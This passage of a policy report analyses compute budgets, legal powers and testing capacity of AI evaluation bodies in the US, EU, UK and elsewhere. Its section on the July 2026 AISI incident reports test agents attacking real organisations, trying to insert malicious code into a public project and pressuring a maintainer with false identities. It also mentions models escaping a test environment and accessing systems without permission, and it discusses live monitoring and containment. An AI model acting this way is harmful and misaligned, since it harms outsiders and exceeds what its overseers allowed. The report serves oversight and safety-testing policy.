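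The earlier estimates for a 1,000-attempt test of Claude Fable 5.2 were $45,500 with 50 million tokens per attempt, $910,000 with a billion, and about $132,000 for a mixed test in which only the ten hardest tasks get a billion. The table shows how many models the centre could test on each budget if it paid list prices and spent the money on nothing else.

| Centre | Compute budget | 50-million-token tests | Mixed tests | Billion-token tests |
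|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present appropriation of $10 million | $0.68 million | 14 | 5 | None |
| Limited, $26 million | $1.8 million | 38 | 13 | 1 |
| Equipped, $84 million | $5.7 million | 125 | 43 | 6 |

On these figures, an equipped centre could give every important new model a thorough hacking test. But hacking is only one of its subjects, and the real cost per model would be higher. IFP points out that a model's best performance depends on its scaffold, so testers have to try several scaffolds to find the best one. Trying five would cut the number of mixed tests from 43 to eight.

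The budget also has to cover research on open-weight models. At $2 per GPU hour, $5.7 million would rent about 325 chips for a year, roughly as many as a 6% share of Isambard-AI. A single fine-tuning attack costing $1 million, the budget OpenAI assumed, would use more than a sixth of the equipped centre's compute budget and more than half of the limited centre's.

A percentage of staff costs is an odd way to budget for compute, because the budget grows only when the centre hires, while the cost of a test depends on how long the models can work on a task, which has risen quickly. The budget comes to about $31,000 per employee, which is not enough to rent two chips for a year. If the ten hardest tasks in the mixed test needed ten billion tokens per attempt instead of one billion, the cost per model would rise from $132,000 to about $950,000. With the same staff, the equipped centre could then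 test about six models a year instead of 43.

IFP also expected the centre's tests to last many years before they needed major updates, so that the staff who built them could move on to running them. AISI's experience suggests otherwise, because the newest models became too capable for its longest hacking tasks. The centre will probably have to keep building longer tests, which will also cost more to run.

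Lower prices, stopping tests early and using large token budgets sparingly would all help, but free access would make the biggest difference. If developers supply the inference without charge, $5.7 million comfortably covers everything else. If the centre has to pay list prices, 8% is probably enough for regular tests with moderate token budgets, but too little for both very long tests of many models and training research. It is unclear which arrangement the centre has now.

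### Testing closed models under agreements

In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They built on earlier partnerships, with terms renegotiated to fit the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that the agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security.

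ExecutiveGov mentions no token quota, credits or request limits, although these largely determine how long the centre's tests can run. Developers often supply model versions with reduced safeguards. The public cannot buy these versions, so developers probably have to set aside servers for them. The centre may then be short of server time even when it has money.

Classified tests have to run on machines approved for classified work. Microsoft and Google both sell cloud services for such work to the government, so a company that signed an agreement could also supply the secure machines. The centre would then not need to buy hardware, but it would depend on that company for both the model and the chips.

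Transformer notes that neither the companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to act on the centre's findings. In May, the Commerce Department removed the page describing the three agreements from its website without explanation. There is no sign that it cancelled the agreements, and two of Transformer's sources said in July that the centre was still testing leading models.

This access appears to have produced fewer public results than AISI's. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. The centre's smaller budget might explain the difference, but the centre may also have reported flaws that the companies did not publish.

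### Testing Chinese models

The centre has more reason to use its own or rented chips for Chinese models. Sending test questions to a Chinese company's servers would show that company what the US government is worried about. The centre can avoid this by running open-weight models elsewhere. It has assessed several such models, including DeepSeek's in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026, and it tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. The cost of the computing for these tests is unclear. The centre may have rented cloud servers, used NIST's own or, for Kimi K3, relied on AISI's.

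Running Kimi K3 probably cost little. The model fits on three servers with eight H100s each, which cost $48 an hour at $2 per GPU hour, or about $8,000 a week. A small team could run it day and night on those servers, although a large test with many attempts at once would need more.

Fine-tuning costs more. Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 would need at least 560 H100s, and renting them for ten days would cost about $270,000. The centre could pay for that once or twice a year even on its present budget, if a cloud company had 560 connected chips free when the centre needed them. So for its work on Chinese open-weight models, the centre is probably shorter of people who can design the attacks and interpret the results than of compute.

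### Public machines it could use

The US government has far more computing power than the British government. The Energy Department's laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and the department already has an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. Its staff have the expertise in nuclear and other weapons that some tests require, and IFP expects the centre to develop such tests with the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre into the department. A separate proposal calls for a high-security government facility for dangerous tests.

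The department also leads the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, which now involves more than a dozen federal agencies. In October 2026, 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium that supports it (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. OpenAI's pledge is 20 times what Congress gives the testing centre in a year.

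NIST joined the Genesis Mission in August through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, not through the testing centre. Wilkinson's report on the pledges does not mention the testing centre. Any credits that reached it would come from companies whose models or chips it might have to assess.

The National AI Research Resource is the nearest American equivalent of the AIRR. It began as a pilot programme in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing, data and software. MacKenzie reports in *House passes approps bill boosting funding for NIST, NAIRR, BIS* that the House of Representatives passed a spending bill with $30 million for it. If spent entirely on GPU hours at $2 each, that would buy 15 million hours, about a third of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for a separate bill to make the resource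 permanent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored it, wants to help universities so that advanced AI research doesn't happen only inside large companies. A government tester would have to compete with those universities for computing time.

There is no public record of the centre having an allocation on any of these machines, though it may have an unannounced one, particularly for classified work. AISI has its dedicated track in writing, while the US centre would have to ask another agency for time, project by project. Even a small allocation would help, because one per cent of a machine the size of Isambard-AI would cost about $1 million a year to rent, more than the present centre would spend on all its compute if it followed IFP's percentages.

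### Proposals for more money

Obernolte also sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre into law. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the authorised money in a separate spending bill. The science committee approved the measure unanimously in June.

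The $20 million is less than the $27 million the administration requested. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's Republican chairman supported a higher figure, and its senior Democrat said she would have voted for the $100 million. According to Transformer, the sum was lower because House rules kept the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

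Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. With the limit in place, the centre might get more from extra money by spending it on compute or contracts than on staff. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Congress has little time left to pass the bill, which will have to be reintroduced if it has not become law by the time a new House, with a Democratic majority, meets on 3 January 2027.

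A larger draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors of AI models. Transformer thought the bill had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, partly because it would override many state AI laws. Under the bill, the centre could need less compute of its own because the auditors would do much of the testing, but it would still need enough to check their work.

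Michael Kratsios, President Trump's senior science adviser, told the House science committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He mainly cited the need to recruit testing experts, who can earn far more in industry, for limited periods of government service. His support makes a budget increase more likely, but his explanation suggests that the first extra money would go on salaries.

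The administration could increase the centre's budget without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of its main research account of about $1.1 billion, or about $770 million. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take 9% of that discretionary money. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off investments, usually tens of millions of dollars a year, which would suit buying a small cluster better than paying salaries. Other agencies could pay the centre to run tests for them, but IFP considers such payments too piecemeal to support even the limited centre.

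IFP also favours a bill to create a NIST foundation, a non-profit through which companies and charities could support the agency's work. The foundation might bring in computing credits or equipment quickly, but it could also leave the centre relying on gifts from the companies it tests. IFP says the centre would still need public money for its core work.

### The halt to published reports and the White House's role

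In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The centre's joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3 still appeared in July. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, ABC News reported.

The halt takes no chips away from the centre, and officials can still read its findings. But outsiders can't learn from the centre's methods or check whether it gave a model enough tokens to show what it could do. The halt also makes a larger budget harder to defend. NIST based its case for the $16 million increase partly on doubling the number of published reports. Under the halt, the centre could do all the extra testing and still miss that target.

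Control of the centre has been shifting towards the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Citing The Information, Reuters reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

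Some observers expect the new arrangement to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House adviser could also get supercomputer time from the Energy Department more easily than a small office within NIST could. Critics worry that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Developers might be less willing to share unreleased models if they thought political rivals or competitors could influence how the White House used the results. However, they might also find it harder to refuse.

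The loss of senior staff is a more immediate problem for an office of about 60 people. One director lasted four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Negotiating test access, computing time and a larger budget takes sustained attention from someone senior, and the acting director also has to run NIST.

### Whether other agencies and companies can do the rest

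A small centre might be enough if others did part of the work. IFP wants the larger budget but accepts much of this argument. It allowed little staff time for tests of general ability because industry already does these well. It also kept its estimate for research on hidden weaknesses low because people outside government can do much of that work. It expects other agencies to help build tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The administration's $27 million request is close to IFP's figure for a limited centre.

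NIST also has people working on AI outside the centre. Under the 2027 request, its AI programme would receive $73 million, or $46 million after the centre's share. In July 2026 NIST introduced a separate platform, AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Combining some of this work with the centre's could avoid paying twice for the same servers and software.

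Developers have the most computing power. They can test a model throughout its training and fine-tune it without needing anyone's permission, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A government centre with $84 million could not match them, and repeating every test they run would be wasteful. It could instead review their methods, rerun a sample of their tests and use its own compute on questions they had neglected. OpenAI itself has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

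A testing centre that relies on borrowed computing power can use it only when the owner agrees. According to IFP, the government's cybersecurity agency still did not have access to Mythos Preview weeks after it came out. The Energy Department could lend the centre thousands of chips, but without developers' model weights, the centre could use them only to test open-weight models. Developers that test their own products also have a commercial interest in the results, and a centre with only enough computing power for short tests would struggle to tell whether a developer's tests had been long enough.

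The case for relying on others is therefore strongest for hardware and routine tests. A sensible arrangement would be for the Energy Department to give the centre a fixed allocation of time on one of its machines for testing Chinese and other open-weight models, while the centre spends most of its own money on staff and long tests of closed models. This might not require extra money from Congress, because the machines already exist, but the department's own scientists would have less time on them.

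## The European AI Office and the smaller national institutes

AISI and the US centre can test a closed model only if its developer agrees. The European AI Office can order a developer to give it access, and can specify how fast the developer's servers must run during the test. The Office has no known AI chips of its own, so this power could be more useful to it than a share of a supercomputer. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Office had used this power.

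### What the law allows

According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the EU AI Act lets the Office evaluate general-purpose models for two purposes, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The first is to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has obtained by formal request is insufficient. The second is to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so today's leading models almost certainly qualify.

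The AI Office may investigate systemic risk after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Article 92 says the Office may do so "in particular" after an alert, which suggests that it can also start without one, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats an alert as a requirement.

Article 92 mentions access through an online connection and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, also lets the European Commission demand the model's weights, the use of the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical or other limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

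The regulation also lets the Commission set minimum requirements for latency, which is how long the servers take to respond, and throughput, which is how much text they process per second. These largely determine how much computing power a tester gets. A tester without legal powers depends on the developer to provide enough servers for very long hacking tests, but the Commission could demand the almost three million tokens a second that the earlier example required. It would need to justify this demand, because the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's aims.

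Neither text specifies who pays for the tokens. A developer that charged list prices for legally required access might be breaking the rule against hindering an evaluation, but it is unclear how a court would decide.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging of the tests. This protects secret test sets, since a developer that recorded the questions could train its next model on them. AISI and Anthropic needed a secure enclave to get similar protection in their trial with OpenMined.

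A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the computing for any test described so far would cost. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market while it investigates, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

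The AI Office's legal power is weakest before a model is released. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises reporting by The New York Times that the Act generally exempts testing before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was unclear whether the Act applied, because the models were still in testing. AISI often gets to test models before release despite having no legal power, but the AI Office may have to wait until they are on the market.

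### Who may do the testing

The Office can use its own staff or have the Commission appoint independent experts. The Commission can choose them from the Scientific Panel, a standing list or through ordinary public procurement. To judge an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and any staff or resources the expert shares with them. Developers may object to an expert they think is unqualified or biased.

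These rules could reduce the already small number of candidates, because organisations that are good at testing models have often worked for the companies that make them. The Commission has to take such connections into account, though they do not automatically exclude an organisation. An evaluator that relies on free computing credits from a developer might also seem to share the developer's resources. If the Commission took that view, it would need to pay for the evaluator's computing itself or find another funder.

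### What the Office has done since August

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August. Since then, the Office is known to have used only its power to demand information, not its powers to evaluate models, order corrective measures or impose fines.

On 24 August, the European AI Office formally asked developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties.

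In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the Office had also asked about outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report, connects the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an incident in which an Anthropic model accessed three organisations' systems without permission. The Office had apparently found it insufficient to rely on the documents that the two companies volunteered.

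According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Office will have legal grounds for an evaluation. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, urged the Commission to proceed to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removing models from the market. This request suggests that no evaluation was publicly under way, though the Office may have begun one without announcing it.

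The slow start is understandable, since the Office has had its powers for only four months and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The Office also faces political pressure. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google under a different law. Still, the power to demand three million tokens a second does little for safety until the Office uses it.

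### Staff and contractors

Soares reports that the Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Press reports in August of 38 additional people probably refer to these posts.

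According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the Office's safety and compliance units alone. The Office would have fewer than that even with the new posts. At least two employees had left for AISI. Transformer puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million the UK institute started with. This money has to cover the whole Office, which also promotes the use of AI in Europe, and the Commission has not published how much of it is spent on computing.

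The Office buys part of its testing expertise from outside. In 2025 it announced a €9,080,000 (about $10.7 million) tender for technical help with AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* notice ties the work to the Commission's enforcement powers, including evaluations under Article 92. The notice divides the work into six contracts, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* lists the value of four.

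| Lot | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, and software for testing agents (two lots) | €2.28 million together |

The last row shows what remains of the total. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the tender lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will supply test sets, assessments of leading models and descriptions of how an attack might happen, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its members include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio, and SecureBio (2026) says it has also developed biological tests for the US centre. Sharing these specialists should save both governments some work. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that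 helped prepare the EU's code of practice for developers, won the work on sociotechnical risks.

These contracts are far too small to pay for much inference. The whole cyber lot is worth about $2.4 million, which at list prices would cover two tests of Claude Fable 5.2, each with 1,000 attempts at a billion tokens per attempt, and leave nothing for the contractor's staff. It could cover many smaller tests, but the Office is evidently buying expertise and software and expects most of the computing to come from elsewhere.

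### European supercomputers

The obvious source of computing power is EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU, European countries and companies that runs some of the world's largest supercomputers. One of them, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI. One per cent of JUPITER would supply 2.1 million GPU hours a year, which would cost $4.2 million to rent at $2 per hour. Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 would occupy about 2% of JUPITER.

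*Compute for Good*, a 2024 proposal, recommended giving the Office its own compute fund for research on evaluating leading AI systems. It also recommended making more use of EuroHPC's machines for trustworthy AI. There is no public record of the Office having received such a fund or an allocation of EuroHPC time. The Commission has been more willing to provide machines for building AI. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced a competition in which one European project will get funding to train a leading model on its supercomputers.

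The Commission also has its own scientific service, the Joint Research Centre. The centre describes a collection of studies by outside scientists on how to assess general-purpose models, for example by their computing power, capabilities and reach (Joint Research Centre, 2025). These studies help the Office decide which models to regulate and what to measure. It is unclear whether the centre also runs tests for the Office.

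The AI Office's lack of a known computing allocation matters little for closed models, because the Commission can demand the use of the developer's machines. It matters more for open-weight models, because legal access adds little when the weights are already public, and the developer may not have enough spare servers to support a long series of fine-tuning attacks. An allocation of 1% of JUPITER would let the Office run these attacks at any time without negotiating with a company.

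### What the Code of Practice asks developers to provide

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how they can do this. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, though the Act still applies to it.

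Under the safety and security chapter, signatories promise their evaluation teams enough computing power for long test runs, parallel runs and repeats. They also promise to draw out a model's full abilities, for instance by adjusting how much compute it may use on a task. This addresses the problem AISI found in its token-budget experiments.

Under the chapter, signatories also bring in independent outside evaluators when they assess a model, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they searched in good time and found nobody qualified. Once a model is on the market, signatories give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may provide this access over the internet, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They also promise not to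 train on the evaluators' questions without permission.

If five outside groups each ran the mixed hacking test of Claude Fable 5.2, priced earlier at about $132,000, free access of this kind would give them about $660,000 worth of tokens for one model and one subject. The tests would probably cost the developer less than that, and it already has the machines. It also profits from the model, so there is a good case for making it pay instead of taxpayers. The Office can then spend its money on staff, who are harder for it to get than computing power.

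The Code requires "adequate" compute and an "adequate" number of evaluators but gives no figures for either. A developer could offer outside evaluators 10 million tokens per attempt and call that adequate, although no model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones with so few. The developer also selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes.

Martino Lena (2026) broadens this criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that developers still largely decide what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without forcing every company to choose the same way. The open letter to EU leaders makes a similar point about the most demanding duties, which depend on what companies declare about themselves. The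 signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much compute a company used.

Both sides of this argument are partly right, because developers can reasonably pay for a test as long as they don't get the final say on its token budget. The Office could ask every developer for the number of tokens per attempt and the success rate at several budgets. That would need hardly any public computing, and it would show whether a test had stopped while scores were still rising. For the few models where the answers looked doubtful, the Office could demand access under Article 92 and run longer tests on the developer's machines. This would work only if developers expected the Office to use that power occasionally.

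The Office has begun to work on the details. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. Another workshop, in January 2027, will discuss "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over a long period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* raises the questions of who should settle disputes about the scope of an assessment and when a company may delay or censor the findings. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Embedded teams would have the developer's computing power nearby, but would need clear rules about how much of it they could use.

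### Four smaller institutes

Most other national institutes have neither the AI Office's legal powers nor AISI's budget. Several can in principle use large public computers, because their governments have invested in AI computing for science and industry. The table compares four of them, with figures mostly from 2022 to 2025.

| Country | Funding | Public computing in the country | Examples of work |
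|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | AI clusters at universities in three provinces, with a larger public system planned | Research grants, joint tests |
| Japan | Part of its parent agency's budget | ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 H200 chips | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming, joint tests |
| Singapore | S$50 million for its host centre in 2022 | ASPIRE 2A+, with 320 H100 chips | Tests in several languages, leadership of joint tests |
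| India | 204.6 million rupees for safe and trusted AI, within a five-year programme | More than 38,000 GPUs that the government rents out at subsidised prices | University projects on deepfakes, bias and making models forget data |

The sums are not strictly comparable. Singapore's institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which also studies privacy and other subjects, so only part of the S$50 million (about US$38 million) pays for AI testing. India's figure covers a whole research theme and is not the institute's budget.

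Canada's funding for its institute works out at about US$7 million a year. If the institute divided its money the way IFP suggested for the US centre, it would have about $475,000 a year for compute. That would pay for ten tests of Claude Fable 5.2 with 50 million tokens per attempt, or three mixed tests, leaving nothing for other models or subjects. Like the US centre, it would depend heavily on free access.

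India has the sharpest contrast between national computing and safety funding. The programme's safety theme receives 204.6 million rupees (about US$2.3 million), or 0.2% of the total budget, while computing receives 44%. However, at the subsidised price of about 65 rupees (less than $1) per GPU hour, the safety theme's entire budget would buy about 3.1 million GPU hours, more than a 5% share of Isambard-AI would supply in a year. India could therefore do substantial research on open-weight models with a modest increase in safety funding, if it had the staff.

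Japan's ABCI 3.0 has more chips than Isambard-AI, and its chips are newer and have more memory. Singapore's machine is much smaller, with 320 chips. They have enough memory to fully fine-tune a trillion-weight model, but not the larger Kimi K3. AISI has a guaranteed share of a national machine, but none of the four institutes is known to have a similar share. They presumably apply for time or rent it, as other users do.

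### A test shared by nine participants

Small institutes can divide up work that none of them could easily do alone. In 2024 several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has run a series of joint tests. The second, in early 2025, examined whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English.

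Singapore led the exercise, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. A language model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages also reviewed them, so the participants could check the model's grades.

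The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automated judge's reliability also varied, so a tester who used it alone could have drawn the wrong conclusion about a language. The participants found that translators had to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human reviewers needed clearer instructions.

The exercise needed very little computing. If each prompt and answer took 1,000 tokens, running 6,000 prompts on both models would use 12 million tokens. Judging the answers might double that, which is still less than half of the 50 million tokens AISI allows for a single attempt at a hacking task. At one byte per weight, the larger model fits on two H100s and the smaller on one. People who could read Telugu or Kiswahili and recognise a harmful answer were scarcer than computing power, and no single institute had them all.

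This division of labour works less well for long tests. In a third exercise, in July 2025, the network tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking, which needs the most compute. The participants mainly wanted to improve their methods, so they did not try to measure the agents' maximum capabilities. In future, they could divide a large set of hacking tasks in the same way, with each paying for its own part. For closed models, however, every participant would need the developer's permission. Among them, only the AI Office could demand it, and that power would cover just its own evaluations.

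## Secure facilities for dangerous tests: the UK pause of 2026 and a US proposal

A hacking test needs a safe place to run as well as tokens. The agent works from machines that the tester controls, and if it can reach real systems, it may attack them. This happened at AISI in July 2026, and the institute then stopped its riskiest hacking tests for about two months, a pause that more chips would not have shortened.

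### The incident

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and connected the agents to the open internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, states that agents had acted against real people and organisations 19 times across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

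AISI had given the agents internet access, and they did not break out of their sandbox, the sealed environment that kept them away from the institute's other systems. The institute had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution.

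Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs influenced each other because an agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Testers normally treat repeated attempts as independent when they estimate a success rate, so an open connection can make the estimate unreliable even if nobody is harmed.

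### How long the pause lasted

Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also stopped related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had improved its security. It said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had finished the first phase of this work and could resume most evaluations that week. Counting from 28 July, the pause lasted about nine weeks.

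It is unclear which tests stopped. AISI had less reason to halt its other evaluations, because they already had fine-grained controls on internet access. On 28 September it published a test, run entirely in simulation, of how often GPT-6 Astra attacks software projects without permission, so some work on new models probably continued.

At the doubling times given earlier, 79 days with small token budgets and 45 days with large ones, the length of hacking task that leading models can handle would have grown by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7 during the nine-week pause.

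AISI was soon testing leading models again. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest range so far, with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted weakness for the agent to find. Both OpenAI models completed it in every finished run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. So the new precautions have not stopped AISI from running very demanding tests, and at least one developer still lets it disable the safeguards.

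### What the three changes cost

Before resuming, AISI tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised the design of its tests. These changes require staff but few chips, and the tighter internet controls may make the tests less realistic.

Real attackers have internet access, and an agent tested without it may fail because it lacks a common tool, so the test would understate what the model could do. Testers can supply approved tools in advance, but someone has to choose and update them, and a capable agent may need one that nobody expected. AISI now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default, so its newer results may also be hard to compare with earlier scores. One benefit for measurement is that agents in separate runs can no longer help each other through public websites.

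Of the three changes, only live monitoring is likely to add noticeably to token costs. AISI's staff discovered the July incident through general security monitoring, three days after the first unsanctioned action, which took place on a Saturday. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detection after the event is not enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

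A second model can monitor an agent by reading all new text in an attempt as it appears. The token mix assumed earlier for Claude Fable 5.2 is 5% new text, so a 50-million-token attempt produces 2.5 million tokens to check. If Fable 5.2 read each passage once, the checking would cost about $20 at list prices, on top of $45.50 for the attempt itself. A model at a tenth of the price would add about $2 but might miss more.

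Checks can also slow a test. If the agent has to wait three seconds for approval before each step, an attempt with 10,000 steps takes more than eight hours longer. AISI could accept that delay in ordinary research, but it would matter when testing a model in the few days before its release.

Staffing is more expensive. Keeping one person on watch day and night takes about five employees, who would cost £500,000 a year at £100,000 each. An on-call rota would be cheaper, provided the software can halt a run by itself until somebody arrives.

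The third change is to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task and to limit in advance what it could do. AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. Fully checking a range like The Last Ones by hand could take an expert about 20 hours. Avoiding faulty instructions will offset some of this effort, since they waste tokens and may push the agent towards the behaviour that AISI wants to prevent.

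Telling agents to stay within bounds is easy, but it is weak protection. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown. In its October analysis of the incident, AISI (2026) likewise wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

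AISI's largest loss was probably the work its staff could not do in the meantime. Several of its teams worked on the improvements, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. If 20 people had spent all nine weeks on them, their pay would have been roughly £350,000. That expense would matter less to AISI than losing 20 specialists from their other work for two months.

### A high-security centre for the United States

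AISI needed to keep agents from reaching the outside world. A government that holds a closed model's weights also has to keep thieves out, which is much more expensive. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington science policy non-profit, proposes enlarging the US testing centre and giving it its own secure computers so that it could do both. The Federation estimates that this would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

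The secure computers would be air-gapped, meaning they would have no connection to outside networks. The Federation wants them protected against the most capable foreign governments, which is Security Level 5 in a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation. The centre would use them for tests that need a model's weights or highly sensitive material, such as questions about the design of nuclear weapons. It would run less sensitive tests at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

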